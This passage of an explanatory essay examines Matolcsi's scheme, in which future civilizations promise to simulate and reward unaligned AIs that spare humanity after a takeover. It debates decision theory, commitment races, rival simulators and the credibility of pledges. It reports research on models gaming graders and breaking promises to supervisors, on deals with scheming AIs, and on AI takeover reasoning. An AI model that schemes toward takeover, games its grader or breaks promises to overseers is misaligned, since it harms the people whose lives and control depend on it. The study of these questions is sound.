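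Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit to the scheme even if they wanted to, since nothing people do today would bind them after superintelligence arrives. He didn't see why Matolcsi's later self should care that an earlier self had yelled at him. He compared the promise to a child's "commitment" to spend all their money on comic books and action figures if they ever became rich, which they would just ignore as an adult.

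Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, had known a few adults who made commitments like this to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Another commenter thought Dai's standard ruled out too much, because most people on the forum who say what they would like to happen in the distant future are trying to make a contract like this with the people living then.

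Matolcsi accepted that he couldn't bind himself, but he thought the comparison helped him because he was asking for only a tiny fraction of the money. If a child solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his future fortune on action figures, Matolcsi thought the child would usually keep the promise as an adult. An adult with a billion dollars would have to spend ten dollars, and many people would probably do that just to be able to tell the story.

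Dai asked why the adult would pay. The adult might do so because he was unsure whether he owed his younger self anything, but Dai expected future people not to share that doubt. Dai also made the point, described earlier, that a hundred-millionth of the universe matters much more to people who can turn every star into something they value for its own sake.

For someone who values resources linearly, giving up a hundred-millionth of the universe is as bad as a one in a hundred million risk of losing all of it. Americans run roughly that risk of death with every mile they drive and hardly think about it, but they do it to get somewhere. A utilitarian would also want something in return for her stars, and the scheme offers her nothing she values as much. She has a better use for even a tiny fraction of the universe. The billionaire buys the action figures because ten dollars is too little for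 him to ask what he is getting for it. Matolcsi needs at least some people in the future to think about planets that way.

By the end of the debate, Matolcsi had settled on a looser promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know whether it would. If the scheme's only downside is leaving a small part of the universe unused, he will argue for it and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless someone has found a serious objection that nobody knew of when he made the promise. If he later became a utilitarian, he couldn't honestly claim that exception on the grounds that ten planets could hold a great many happy people, because everyone in the debate already knew that in 2024. He invited other people to leave similar promises in the comments.

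### At the cash machine

A civilization that followed updateless decision theory might keep the promise even if it had not bound itself to do so. It would follow the policy that looked best before it knew whether it would be safe. In the example with one real world, a policy of keeping the promise was worth forty planets on average, so the civilization should keep it.

Soares thinks people misunderstand this reasoning when they describe it in terms of commitments. He would pay the driver in Parfit's story even if he had promised nothing, because when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines himself dying in the desert. He expects some competent civilizations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, and to give up resources to save the people in those branches. They will picture all the branches without marking one as the real one, so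 he expects them to prefer an outcome in which everyone lives and the lucky are slightly poorer to one in which the unlucky die.

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni asked Dai why anyone's later self would go along with this against its own interests. Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still prefers it to any other specific theory he knows. He said that if his later self follows something like it, it will be because that self thinks it is right. He was even less keen on building it into AIs, which might then never give it up.

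DiGiovanni cares only about the real world. As far as he can tell, the usual reason for acting as though unreal worlds mattered is that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time, and he sees no independent case for that requirement. Dai found this puzzling. At the cash machine, you know everything you knew in the desert and also how things turned out, so he asked why your earlier self would want to overrule your better-informed later self if your values hadn't changed. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives. In the desert, you gain if the driver predicts that you will pay, but by the time you reach the machine, he has already made his prediction and you gain by keeping your money.

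This seems consistent, and an AI in a lost world couldn't rule out that safe people would reason the same way. But DiGiovanni's objection is much weaker if the lost worlds are real, because the people in them are then real too. Someone who cares about them as much as about her own world will want to save them just as much after learning that she is safe. She must also think that her choice makes a difference to them, though, and a causal reasoner could care about them and still conclude that nothing she does now will affect them.

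Greenblatt concluded that committing in advance matters only under fairly narrow assumptions. You would have to care less about other universes than about your own, since otherwise you could decide later to compensate the AIs. You would also have to follow *evidential decision theory*, the view that you should choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. On that view, your commitment can be welcome evidence that similar people elsewhere have committed too. A causal reasoner doesn't think her commitment affects theirs, and an updateless reasoner would act as if she had committed even if she hadn't.

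Even for updateless people, this argument for keeping the promise has two gaps. One is that they judge the old policy by the values they have now. A total utilitarian values an Earth no more than any other planet, so in the same example she would conclude that the policy lost nine and a half planets on average, and she would refuse to keep the promise. Updateless reasoning protects the promise when people's situation changes but not when their values do, and Matolcsi fears both kinds of change.

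The AI must also be able to tell civilizations that would keep their promise from those that wouldn't. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI has to make its highest-stakes choices during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be very good at predicting distant civilizations. If it would make the same guess either way, a civilization gains nothing by being trustworthy. Suppose that every AI would spare its humans if the civilization were certain to keep its promise. The civilization would then give up ten planets on average, and the benefit would be worth fifty if no AI would otherwise have spared anyone. If more than 80% of AIs would have spared their humans even with no chance of the promise being kept, the civilization would give up more than it gained.

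### Insurance for young civilizations

Greenblatt also gave an argument from insurance. Suppose that many young civilizations don't know how good they will be at aligning AI, and each would like the lucky ones to rescue the unlucky ones. Without communicating, each adopts a policy of spending at least a thousandth of its resources, if it succeeds, on rescuing others that would have done the same. Matolcsi later thought he should have emphasized this description of his scheme more, and he added that the civilizations also wouldn't know how big their universes were.

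Soares objected that competent civilizations would leave the insurance pool, because after a little more thought they would know they had never been in much danger. In his analogy, nobody joins a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumor in his throat, though people may still give him money as charity.

Greenblatt replied that you would want to join at age ten, before you started smoking. He imagined a selfish society where everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. Many ten-year-olds would agree to give up a millionth of that fortune if they got it, in return for very good health insurance if they didn't. A millionth of a galaxy is about 100,000 stars, and each person who becomes that rich would only have to insure about nine others.

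He saw this as counterfactual mugging again, with an unknown fact in place of the coin. Suppose God's demand depends on whether the 20th digit of pi is odd. You could look it up, but beforehand you would want to be someone who pays either way. Similarly, each planet's civilization might be able to work out by thinking whether its chance of a takeover is nearly one or nearly zero. If they all start at 50%, they should all prefer to make the deal before they work it out.

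Soares thought the two cases were different because you can easily ignore a late digit of pi when making a decision, but your competence affects how you make every decision. Civilizations would have to evaluate the deal without using whatever skill they have at evaluating deals, which he compared to a contract that is void if you read the fine print. A competent civilization would suspect a swindle. It could also find better insurance against threats in its own territory. For example, if it thought a few rogues there might launch a dangerous AI, it could work out what that AI would want and make it an offer directly.

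A later commenter answered that a superintelligence would be making this decision, not people like us. It would look for partners and reward them. Its thinking needn't depend on how competent its makers were, so it could set that fact aside, as you can set aside a digit of pi. This is a good answer to the objection about fine print. It shows that the superintelligence *could* join the pool, but to think that it should, you still have to accept updateless reasoning or something close to it.

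Greenblatt also denied that the deal depends on fooling anyone, since the pool could consist only of civilizations that looked about as competent as ours. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85%. Even if the civilizations' fates were closely linked and things went badly, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand to stay in control. If exactly one in a thousand did, each survivor would have to spend about one part in 100,000 of its universe to compensate AIs for a year's delay with rivals. That is a hundred times what Matolcsi thinks would be easy to raise, but a hundredth of what Greenblatt's insurers set aside.

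Soares estimated what people in a doomed world would get if survivors spent a millionth of their resources, one civilization in a thousand survived, and the AI charged a thousand times the normal price to cover distance, fees and rival offers. The result was a trillionth of a universe, or about 1.5 billion stars. He doubted they would get even that, because the civilizations in the pool might nearly all fail together and other bidders might offer the AI more. Alien insurers might also buy the wrong thing, such as freedom and a budget of wishes for every human, which many people might not survive.

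The two sides also disagreed about how much one civilization's decision has to do with another's. Matolcsi thinks that by deciding to keep our promises if we win, we help save ourselves if we lose, because survivors elsewhere reason much as we do. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child may be right, but he deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi answered that the comparison works for survivors whose history split from ours long ago, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today. If Soares is right, a safe civilization has little reason to treat keeping its promises as insurance, because its own choice is almost no evidence of what anyone else will do.

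### Keeping other people's promises

A simpler reason to keep a promise is that you made it. But the people who must keep this one may not have made it, and philosophers and politicians have long disagreed about whether one generation can bind another. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to calculate that a public debt should lapse after nineteen years. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who accept the improvements should help pay for them.

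Madison's argument supports the promise only weakly. A safe civilization would have inherited a great deal from the people of the 2020s, perhaps including some of the work that made its AI safe, but none of this came from the promise to unaligned AIs. At most, the promise served as insurance. A homeowner owes his premium even if his house never burns down, but he has an insurer who would have paid him if it had, and the civilization may not have had an equivalent.

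Governments keep some very old promises. In the Treaty of Canandaigua (1794), the United States promised the Six Nations of the Iroquois Confederacy $4,500 worth of goods a year, and more than two centuries later it was still sending them cloth. The same treaty promised the Seneca, one of the six, that the United States would never disturb them on their land, but in the 1960s the government built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of it. If safe civilizations also keep promises that require very little of them but break those that get in their way, Matolcsi is right to ask for so little.

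Some of those who made the promise may live long enough to keep it themselves. Thomas Hobbes thought nobody can be bound to himself, because anyone who can bind can also release. Parfit described a way around this in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows he may lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. He does ask in middle age, and Parfit thought she might feel that nobody could release her from the promise, because the young man she made it to no longer exists.

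That promise survives because someone other than the person who made it can insist that it be kept. Matolcsi made his promise in public, so his readers might insist on it too. But if humanity wins, the surviving readers will be as safe as he is, and they may be just as willing to release him from it.

### A creditor who can't collect

The promise to reward the AIs is easier to defend than the promise to simulate them, because it is owed to someone. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong because you have led someone to rely on you for something they wanted to be sure of. A simulated AI that accepts the offer has relied on it completely, because it has permanently rewritten its own code. If the simulators then withhold the reward, the AI can't do anything about it, since they control the computer it runs on.

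The simulators have also, in effect, made the offer themselves, because the AI learned about it in a world they built. If that world contains a copy of Matolcsi's essay, they put it there or let it appear, knowing what the AI might conclude from it. So they would be cheating the AI if they didn't honor the offer, even if Jefferson was right that they aren't bound by their ancestors' promises. They could remove every trace of the offer from the simulated world, but then the AI would have less reason to accept it, and they would have less reason to run the simulation.

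A civilization that ran these simulations to help people in lost worlds would also have little reason to cheat, because those people are safer only if AIs expect such civilizations to keep their promises. Civilizations that simulate AIs out of curiosity, without meaning to reward them, are a bigger worry.

The promise to simulate is different, because no AI will have rewritten itself for nothing if the civilization never runs the simulations. J. J. C. Smart described a similar promise in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961). A man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his hoard of gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. The companion gets home, where nobody else knows about the promise. Smart, a utilitarian, thought the companion should give the gold to the Royal Adelaide Hospital instead. Many people think this would wrong the dead man. A civilization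 that used its planets for happy people instead of simulations would be following Smart's advice. Unlike the companion, it would have nobody in its own world to answer to, because the promise was never needed there.

People in the winning branch may owe it to people in other branches to keep the promise. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, and the winning and losing branches split after Matolcsi published his essay in September 2024, then some of the people who die in the losing branches read the promise before the split. Like the man on the island, they can't release anyone from it. This doesn't apply to people in worlds that split from ours 200 years ago, or to aliens elsewhere in the universe, because they never heard the promise from anyone in the winning branch.

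Most moral views also hold that a promise to do wrong isn't binding. If a safe civilization concluded that the simulations would seriously wrong the people inside them, its promise to run them would lapse, no matter who it was made to. The promise to pay would still stand, because paying an AI that already exists needn't wrong anyone if what it wants is harmless.

### How much belief the deal needs

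An AI doesn't need to be sure of either promise. If *h* and *k* are again the chances that a civilization keeps its promises to simulate and to pay, then by the earlier inequality the AI should cooperate when

*h·k* > (1 − *a*)·*C*/(*a·n·R*).

Suppose half of civilizations succeed (*a*), each runs two simulations (*n*), and the reward is ten planets (*R*). The right side is then *C*/20, where *C* is the number of planets the AI gives up by sparing people. If it gives up one planet, it should accept as long as it thinks the chance that both promises hold is above 5%.

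This makes Dai's doubt less damaging. He said that the argument loses much of its force if nobody knows what safe people will decide. A commenter replied that a young AI won't know either, so it will put the chance at 50% and still accept. Ignorance alone doesn't justify that figure, but the AI needs only 5%. If the AI gave each promise a 50% chance independently, the chance of both would be 25%, which is still enough.

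The threshold rises in proportion to what the AI gives up. It is 25% if sparing people means giving up five planets and 50% if it means giving up ten. At twenty planets, the AI would be indifferent even if it fully trusted the promise. The civilization can make up for the AI's doubt by offering a larger reward. An AI that saw only a 1% chance of getting the reward would accept the original deal if the reward were raised above fifty planets. A larger reward is more tempting to withhold, so the AI may trust the promise less, but raising the reward still helps unless trust falls by a larger factor than the reward grows. Offering 1,000 planets instead of ten would backfire only if it made the AI less than a hundredth as confident of getting them.

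Trust matters much more if sparing people delays the AI by a year. The table shows how confident the AI must be that the civilization will keep both promises, if the civilization offers one ten-millionth of its universe, the amount Matolcsi thinks it could easily raise.

| Share of civilizations that succeed | A year's delay, no rivals | A year's delay, with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 10% |
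| 20% | 0.8% | 40% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 20% | no chance is high enough |

Without rivals, an AI could accept the offer even if it had very little trust in human promises. With rivals, it would need much more trust, unless many civilizations succeed. If sparing people also added a one in 10,000 chance of losing everything, no amount of trust would justify accepting an offer of this size. Even if half of all civilizations succeeded and the AI was certain they would keep their promises, each would have to offer more than one ten-thousandth of its universe.

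So far, *h* has been the chance that the civilization as a whole decides to run its simulations, but Matolcsi thinks individuals could fund them. If the people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, each would get nearly two galaxies. Two simulations with a reward of ten planets each would take only twenty planets, which one person could easily provide. Covering a year's delay with rivals would take the shares of about 80 people when half of civilizations succeed. It would be enough for one in every million people to give up 1% of their share each, even if everyone else had found reasons not to keep the promise.

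The AI therefore only has to estimate how much a small minority would give. It doesn't have to trust Matolcsi in particular or decide whether most people would become total utilitarians. This makes the promise much easier to believe, provided that people go on disagreeing. If everyone who thinks long enough arrives at the same values, there will be no such minority, and the AI will again have to guess at a single decision. Matolcsi replied that a future without even a tiny dissenting faction, or one that stopped such a faction from acting on its values, doesn't sound very glorious to him. He was explaining why he hopes for disagreement, which doesn't give the AI a reason to expect that people will go on disagreeing.

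The minority would also need the majority's permission to run the simulations. People can usually spend their own money as they like, but a deterrence simulation may put billions of other people in danger. A majority that thought the simulations were cruel could forbid them and still let the minority give its planets away. The funders could then reward only those AIs whose choices they could predict without creating anyone, and an AI that reasons causally would have no reason to care about that reward.

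## What could make the promise believable, and what are the risks of binding oneself?

An AI that has just taken over its world has to judge the promise by what the people around it wrote, funded and did, because it can't ask the people who might reward it what they intend to do. It can only guess that people who succeeded at alignment in other worlds were much the same. So evidence that the promise will be kept helps only if it also exists in worlds where AI takes over.

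### What a public pledge tells an AI

Matolcsi says he wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mainly to supply this sort of evidence. If an unaligned AI takes over, he can't keep his pledge, because he will never own a planet. But the pledge is still evidence that somebody in this civilization thought of the scheme and wanted to carry it out. If so, somebody in a civilization that succeeded at alignment probably did too. For that to happen, Matolcsi thinks, a civilization needs only to have been unsure about alignment before it succeeded, which he expects to be common.

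A pledge is weak evidence that the promise will be kept, because anyone can post one. Suppose an AI starts with a 10% chance that successful civilizations keep the promise, and thinks civilizations that would keep it are twice as likely to produce such pledges as those that wouldn't. Reading one raises its estimate to about 18%. If both kinds are equally likely to produce them, reading one changes nothing. A commenter expected an AI that found the message in its training data to mostly ignore it, since there is so much other nonsense there. The AI also reads only the pledges of people who lost. The winners may differ from them in ways that matter, for instance by being more careful and more utilitarian.

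A pledge can at least make it easier for an AI to predict what people will do. Greenblatt thought people should make their likely payment policy clear for this reason. He also thought a binding, well-specified commitment might work on an AI that was still bad at predicting distant civilizations. But to save people here, aliens or people in other branches would have to make similar commitments.

### Money with instructions attached

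Setting money aside makes a promise more believable than a comment does, because it costs something now. People have tried to control their money after death for centuries, with mixed results. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen over the next two hundred years. By 1990 the two funds held about $6.5 million, though their managers had long since put most of the money into things other than these loans.

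Rich families in medieval England endowed chantries, where priests were to pray for the founders' souls forever. In 1547, with Protestants in charge, Parliament dissolved the chantries and gave their property to the Crown. The new rulers thought the prayers helped nobody, and Matolcsi fears his later self will think roughly the same about rewarding distant AIs.

A California court was more loyal to a dead woman's wishes. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her fortune to help people in Marin County, which was already rich. The fortune grew enormously, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer places nearby, where it would do more good. The court refused in 1986. A utilitarian trustee in charge of planets promised to a paperclip maximizer would similarly ask to use some of them where they would do more good.

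A trust for unaligned AIs would need a court like that to survive the arrival of superintelligence, and someone to bring the case. English and American courts have generally refused to uphold private trusts with no identifiable beneficiary who could enforce them. A foundation with human trustees could avoid this problem, but the trustees could change their minds. An AI that found such a foundation would learn that some people cared enough to spend money on the scheme, but much less about whether the foundation's counterpart elsewhere still existed.

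### Writing the promise into the AI

A civilization could bind itself most tightly by building the promise into its own superintelligence, which would then run the simulations and supply the resources for them, regardless of what people later thought. An unaligned AI might even find good evidence of such a commitment in its own training records. If it saw there that its makers had tried and failed to build the promise into it, it could infer that similar people had built the same promise into AIs that turned out aligned.

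Dai's reason for not building updateless decision theory into AIs is that they might never give it up. That concern applies even more strongly to a promise this specific. Greenblatt thinks Matolcsi's level of payment is wrong and that people will probably find a much better approach in the future. A superintelligence with the 2024 terms fixed in its goals would keep paying ten planets per simulation, and would keep running the simulations even if it discovered that they seriously wronged the people inside. Greenblatt suggested a general commitment to follow whatever turns out to be basically the right decision theory. This is much safer, but an AI would have to work out the right theory before it knew what people had promised.

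### Small promises, kept now

Developers have already made some promises to AI systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it publicly releases for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them means someone could run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

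Anthropic has acted on some of its models' stated preferences. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes a recommendation that Anthropic help users cope with losing models they were attached to, and Anthropic's support pages now have a section on adapting to new models. The same article compares interviewing a model to a pastry chef asking his croissant whether it is flaky. If a model's stated preferences are only what its training taught it to say, Anthropic may be keeping its word to nobody. A later AI could still learn something about Anthropic from seeing that the company kept its word.

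Other proposals would pay AIs for cooperating. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers AIs that have goals of their own but aren't yet strong enough to take over. Such an AI may expect its developers to replace it before it can take over, so it might reveal its goals or do honest work in exchange for payment later. Finlinson's *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare* (2025) argues for cooperating with misaligned AIs as well as controlling them. Matolcsi thinks that if things go well, people should give planets, or even percentages of the universe, to the AIs that worked for them.

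*AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* (2026) explains why a modest reward might be enough to deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Suppose humanity could either have the solar system and a dozen more stars for certain, or gamble on getting the whole universe, with extinction if it lost. Someone who values every additional star equally should gamble even if the chance of winning is only about one in 10²⁰. The essay's author isn't sure about gambling even at 50%. An AI with similar feelings about risk might confess a takeover plan instead of attempting it, provided that people wouldn't just switch it off for confessing. The essay therefore recommends rewarding such an AI according to its own values. As a way to make the promise credible, it mentions Cleo Nardo's idea that the AI could be represented by people it can trust because of their past public conduct. It also recommends treating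 today's models well in ways that require little sacrifice, because later models may expect the same treatment.

Keeping an easy promise is only limited evidence that a civilization will keep a hard one. Suppose an AI thinks a civilization is equally likely to break its promises to AIs, keep only the easy ones, or keep them all. A long record of keeping easy promises rules out the first kind, so the chance of the third rises from a third to a half. A longer record wouldn't raise it further, because the second kind would have produced the same record. The rise could still matter. In the earlier case where one in five civilizations succeeds and sparing people delays an AI with rivals by a year, the AI needs 40% confidence in the promise for sparing them to be worthwhile.

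Giving up ten planets would be trivial for a civilization with many galaxies, perhaps more so than storing old models is for Anthropic. But Anthropic's customers, employees and future models are watching what it does, while a safe civilization would have nobody to impress. An AI should therefore give more weight to promises that developers kept when they could have broken them unnoticed, though these are also the hardest for it to find out about.

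Developers also have practical reasons to be careful about what they promise. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI to a dog in training. A hungry dog works harder for food, but only if it thinks obeying is the best way to get fed. If the trainer can't see the dog, or food is lying around, hunger makes it less helpful. That is a reason to give an AI some of what it wants now rather than make all of it depend on a distant promise.

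Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, treats Claude's moral status as an open question. *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* argues that this amounts to telling Claude it may be selfish and unaligned, which could make it so. A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping promises to models without training them to think they are owed something, though a promise won't influence an AI that never hears about it.

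### Can documents change what an AI does?

Matolcsi thinks an AI in a simulation would have to predict what will earn a high reward, much as it did in training. A July 2026 experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, is relevant because it studied models that act on what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is the program or model that scores an AI's answers. When a user asked a late training version of one model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

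The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain programming style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy read the reverse. They then subtracted the second copy's rate of using that style from the first copy's rate. If the first used it 70% of the time and the second 20%, for example, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points.

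They tested several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The gap grew as training went on, while conflicts between authorities other than the grader produced small gaps that stayed fairly flat. The model's honesty also came to depend on the documents it had read. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. The early version's behavior depended on this much less. As a check, they also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

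So what an AI has read about rewards can change what it does, including whether it keeps a promise. But these documents concerned a grader, and training had repeatedly rewarded the models for satisfying graders. They have no similar experience of a simulator giving them a planet. The open question is the title of a February 2026 essay that links to Matolcsi's: *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* An AI might care only about the score it is about to get, and then a reward after a billion years of good behavior wouldn't interest it. If it does care about distant rewards, the developers lose some of their influence over it, because anyone who might reward it later can compete with them.

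The experiment also gives an AI a reason to distrust published pledges. Developers can now write thousands of false documents about future rewards and train an AI to believe them. An AI that knows this can't be sure that Matolcsi ever existed, let alone that anyone meant to keep his promise.

### How people treat weaker animals

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay thought people should apply the argument to themselves. If an AI should spare humans in case their descendants are simulating it, then humans should be kind to crows in case a civilization descended from crows is simulating them. The commenter called such a civilization the "Corvid-god" and mentioned whales, elephants and Neanderthals as other candidates.

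Someone replied that people could wait to consider what the Corvid-god wants until they can build simulations themselves. The commenter said that was too late, because the time to consider it is when you can first make an agreement. Matolcsi does ask AIs to spare humans before they can build powerful simulations. An AI could also spare the humans at first and kill them later if no trade turned out to be available. But another participant pointed out that most of the loss from sparing people comes early, so an AI that waits has already taken most of that loss.

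Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well and that the argument gives them a little extra reason to, but he didn't think the two cases were equally strong. He doesn't expect humans to simulate worlds where crows build factories and then reward the crows for being nice to baboons. He said that some people who live through the arrival of superintelligence will remember fearing for their families and wishing for a promise like his, while no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to primates or wished for such a promise.

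That is a good reason to doubt that crows are simulating us, but an AI could still use our treatment of animals as evidence about people. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and those animals can't retaliate. An AI that wanted to know how people treat the weak when they have power and nothing to fear could learn more from this than from a pledge. It would also find people who give up meat and money to help animals that can do nothing for them. Matolcsi's scheme needs only a small minority of such people, as long as the majority lets them act.

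### Binding yourself too early

Any of these methods could make the promise too binding. Shlegeris advised Matolcsi against committing himself because acausal trade is "potentially really scary," and Matolcsi accepted that nobody should make blanket commitments before people know how to handle blackmail.

Matolcsi's own terms show how an AI could exploit a binding promise. They offer more to an AI that minds delay more, so an AI that foresaw this could rewrite itself to care more about delay and get a better deal. Matolcsi would also offer a bigger deal to an AI with horrifying plans for its universe, which could encourage an AI to adopt such plans. Simulators who had bound themselves to a fixed rule might have to reward goals that an AI had adopted to get a better deal, which they could refuse to do if they were still free to choose.

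Daniel Kokotajlo described a further danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Suppose two civilizations are dividing ten planets. Each gets what it demands if the demands add up to ten or less, and otherwise both get nothing. If one irrevocably demands eight and the other learns of it, the other does best to ask for two, so each wants to commit first. But if both commit to demanding eight before hearing from the other, both get nothing.

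Parties who can't communicate have no shared clock, so committing first means committing before working out what the other will do. This gives the advantage to whoever stops thinking soonest. Kokotajlo worried that powerful agents would bind themselves before they knew enough to see the consequences. Updateless decision theory doesn't obviously prevent this, since agents that use it also follow the policy that looked best before they learned what others had done.

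Deterrence simulations require both sides to commit early. The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes much smarter, and people have to make their promise before they are safe. Suppose people bind themselves to give at most ten planets, while an AI binds itself to spare nobody for less than a hundred. Both might have preferred a deal at twenty, but neither could change its commitment. The civilization would keep its planets, and the people in the world lost to the AI would die.

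### Whoever runs the most simulations

Matolcsi described the danger of rival simulators two months after his first essay, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). The title refers to Paul Christiano's argument about an idealized prediction method that favors hypotheses a short program can describe. Matolcsi thinks the danger arises even without that method, and gives the example of a superintelligent Oracle that only makes honest predictions.

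Humanity is in a dispute with aliens and asks the Oracle whether the President would approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity fought, and whether he would if it gave in. By any normal calculation, fighting looks better. But the Oracle reasons that some civilizations may run millions of low-compute simulations of Oracles at moments like this. It concludes that it is probably in one, and that its simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than human ones, because it thinks the aliens' values are more common. It therefore expects the simulators to make the simulated President approve of giving in. The Oracle predicts approval and humanity gives in, but no simulators make the real President approve.

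Matolcsi blames this partly on the Oracle considering what is probable but not how much depends on it. Someone in base reality can affect a whole universe, while someone in a short simulation can affect almost nothing. As he wrote, Matolcsi suspected that he was in a brief simulation, and he thought there was a decent chance that a thank-you message would appear in the sky when he finished. He still wouldn't have bet a friend $100 that it would appear, because the money would be worth very little to him if he won.

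This correction doesn't undermine his deterrence scheme, because an AI that weighs the stakes still compares ten planets in a simulation with one in base reality. But he wanted to run many simulations partly to persuade AIs that don't weigh the stakes consistently. Those AIs are most like the Oracle, and anyone could sway them by running more simulations than the humans do.

Rivals might do this with much less computing power. On the earlier estimates, simulating eight billion brains takes between eight and 8,000 times as much computing power as running the young AI. If a rival could fake everything the AI saw without simulating any brains, it would need between a ninth and an eight-thousandth of the computing power required to simulate both, and it wouldn't have to give anyone an afterlife.

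Another commenter worried about rivals who started much earlier. Suppose the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilization with an aligned superintelligence, while only 5% of all worlds produce humans and 0.01% of all worlds produce an aligned human civilization. The crocodiles' descendants would then control 2,000 times as many worlds as aligned humans would. Before considering humans, an AI might decide to find out what the most powerful group of simulators wanted and trade with them.

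Rivals with more worlds would still need a reason to want the humans dead. If they don't care about the Earth, the humans can outbid them for it, at least if the AI compares payments. Matolcsi also admits that manipulation like the Oracle's probably won't matter in practice for some time. But if an AI can be persuaded to spare people by the argument that it is probably in a simulation, the same argument can persuade it to do other things, so its makers would be unwise to build such an AI on purpose.

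### A promise with a way out

Matolcsi's revised pledge, from the comments on his first essay, takes some of these dangers into account. He wrote that blackmail and similar problems "might be lurking in the shadows" of acausal trade, and that nobody should promise specific actions until people know how to deal with these problems, which he expects they will. So he kept only the looser promise described earlier, which lapses if a serious new objection turns up or if the scheme would take more than a small part of the universe.

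He asked others who fear that AI will kill everyone, but who aren't strict utilitarians about the far future, to promise to contribute if they ever control whole star systems. Readers could mark their agreement with his sentence instead of writing a comment.

The exceptions weaken the promise, and more signatures only partly compensate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no serious new objection turns up, and that if none does, each signer independently has a 10% chance of following through. With one signer, the chance that somebody runs the simulations is 3%, which is below the 5% that an AI needs in the simplest case, even if it is sure of being rewarded. With ten signers, the chance is almost 20%. With a thousand, it is practically 30%, and more signers cannot raise it above that because a good enough objection would release them all.

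The signers will also decide for themselves whether an objection is serious, when they are safe and may be looking for a reason to keep their planets. An AI should allow for that, but it should also doubt that a wise civilization would keep an unconditional promise after discovering that it was harmful. Matolcsi's weaker pledge at least describes something a sensible person might still want to do a million years later.
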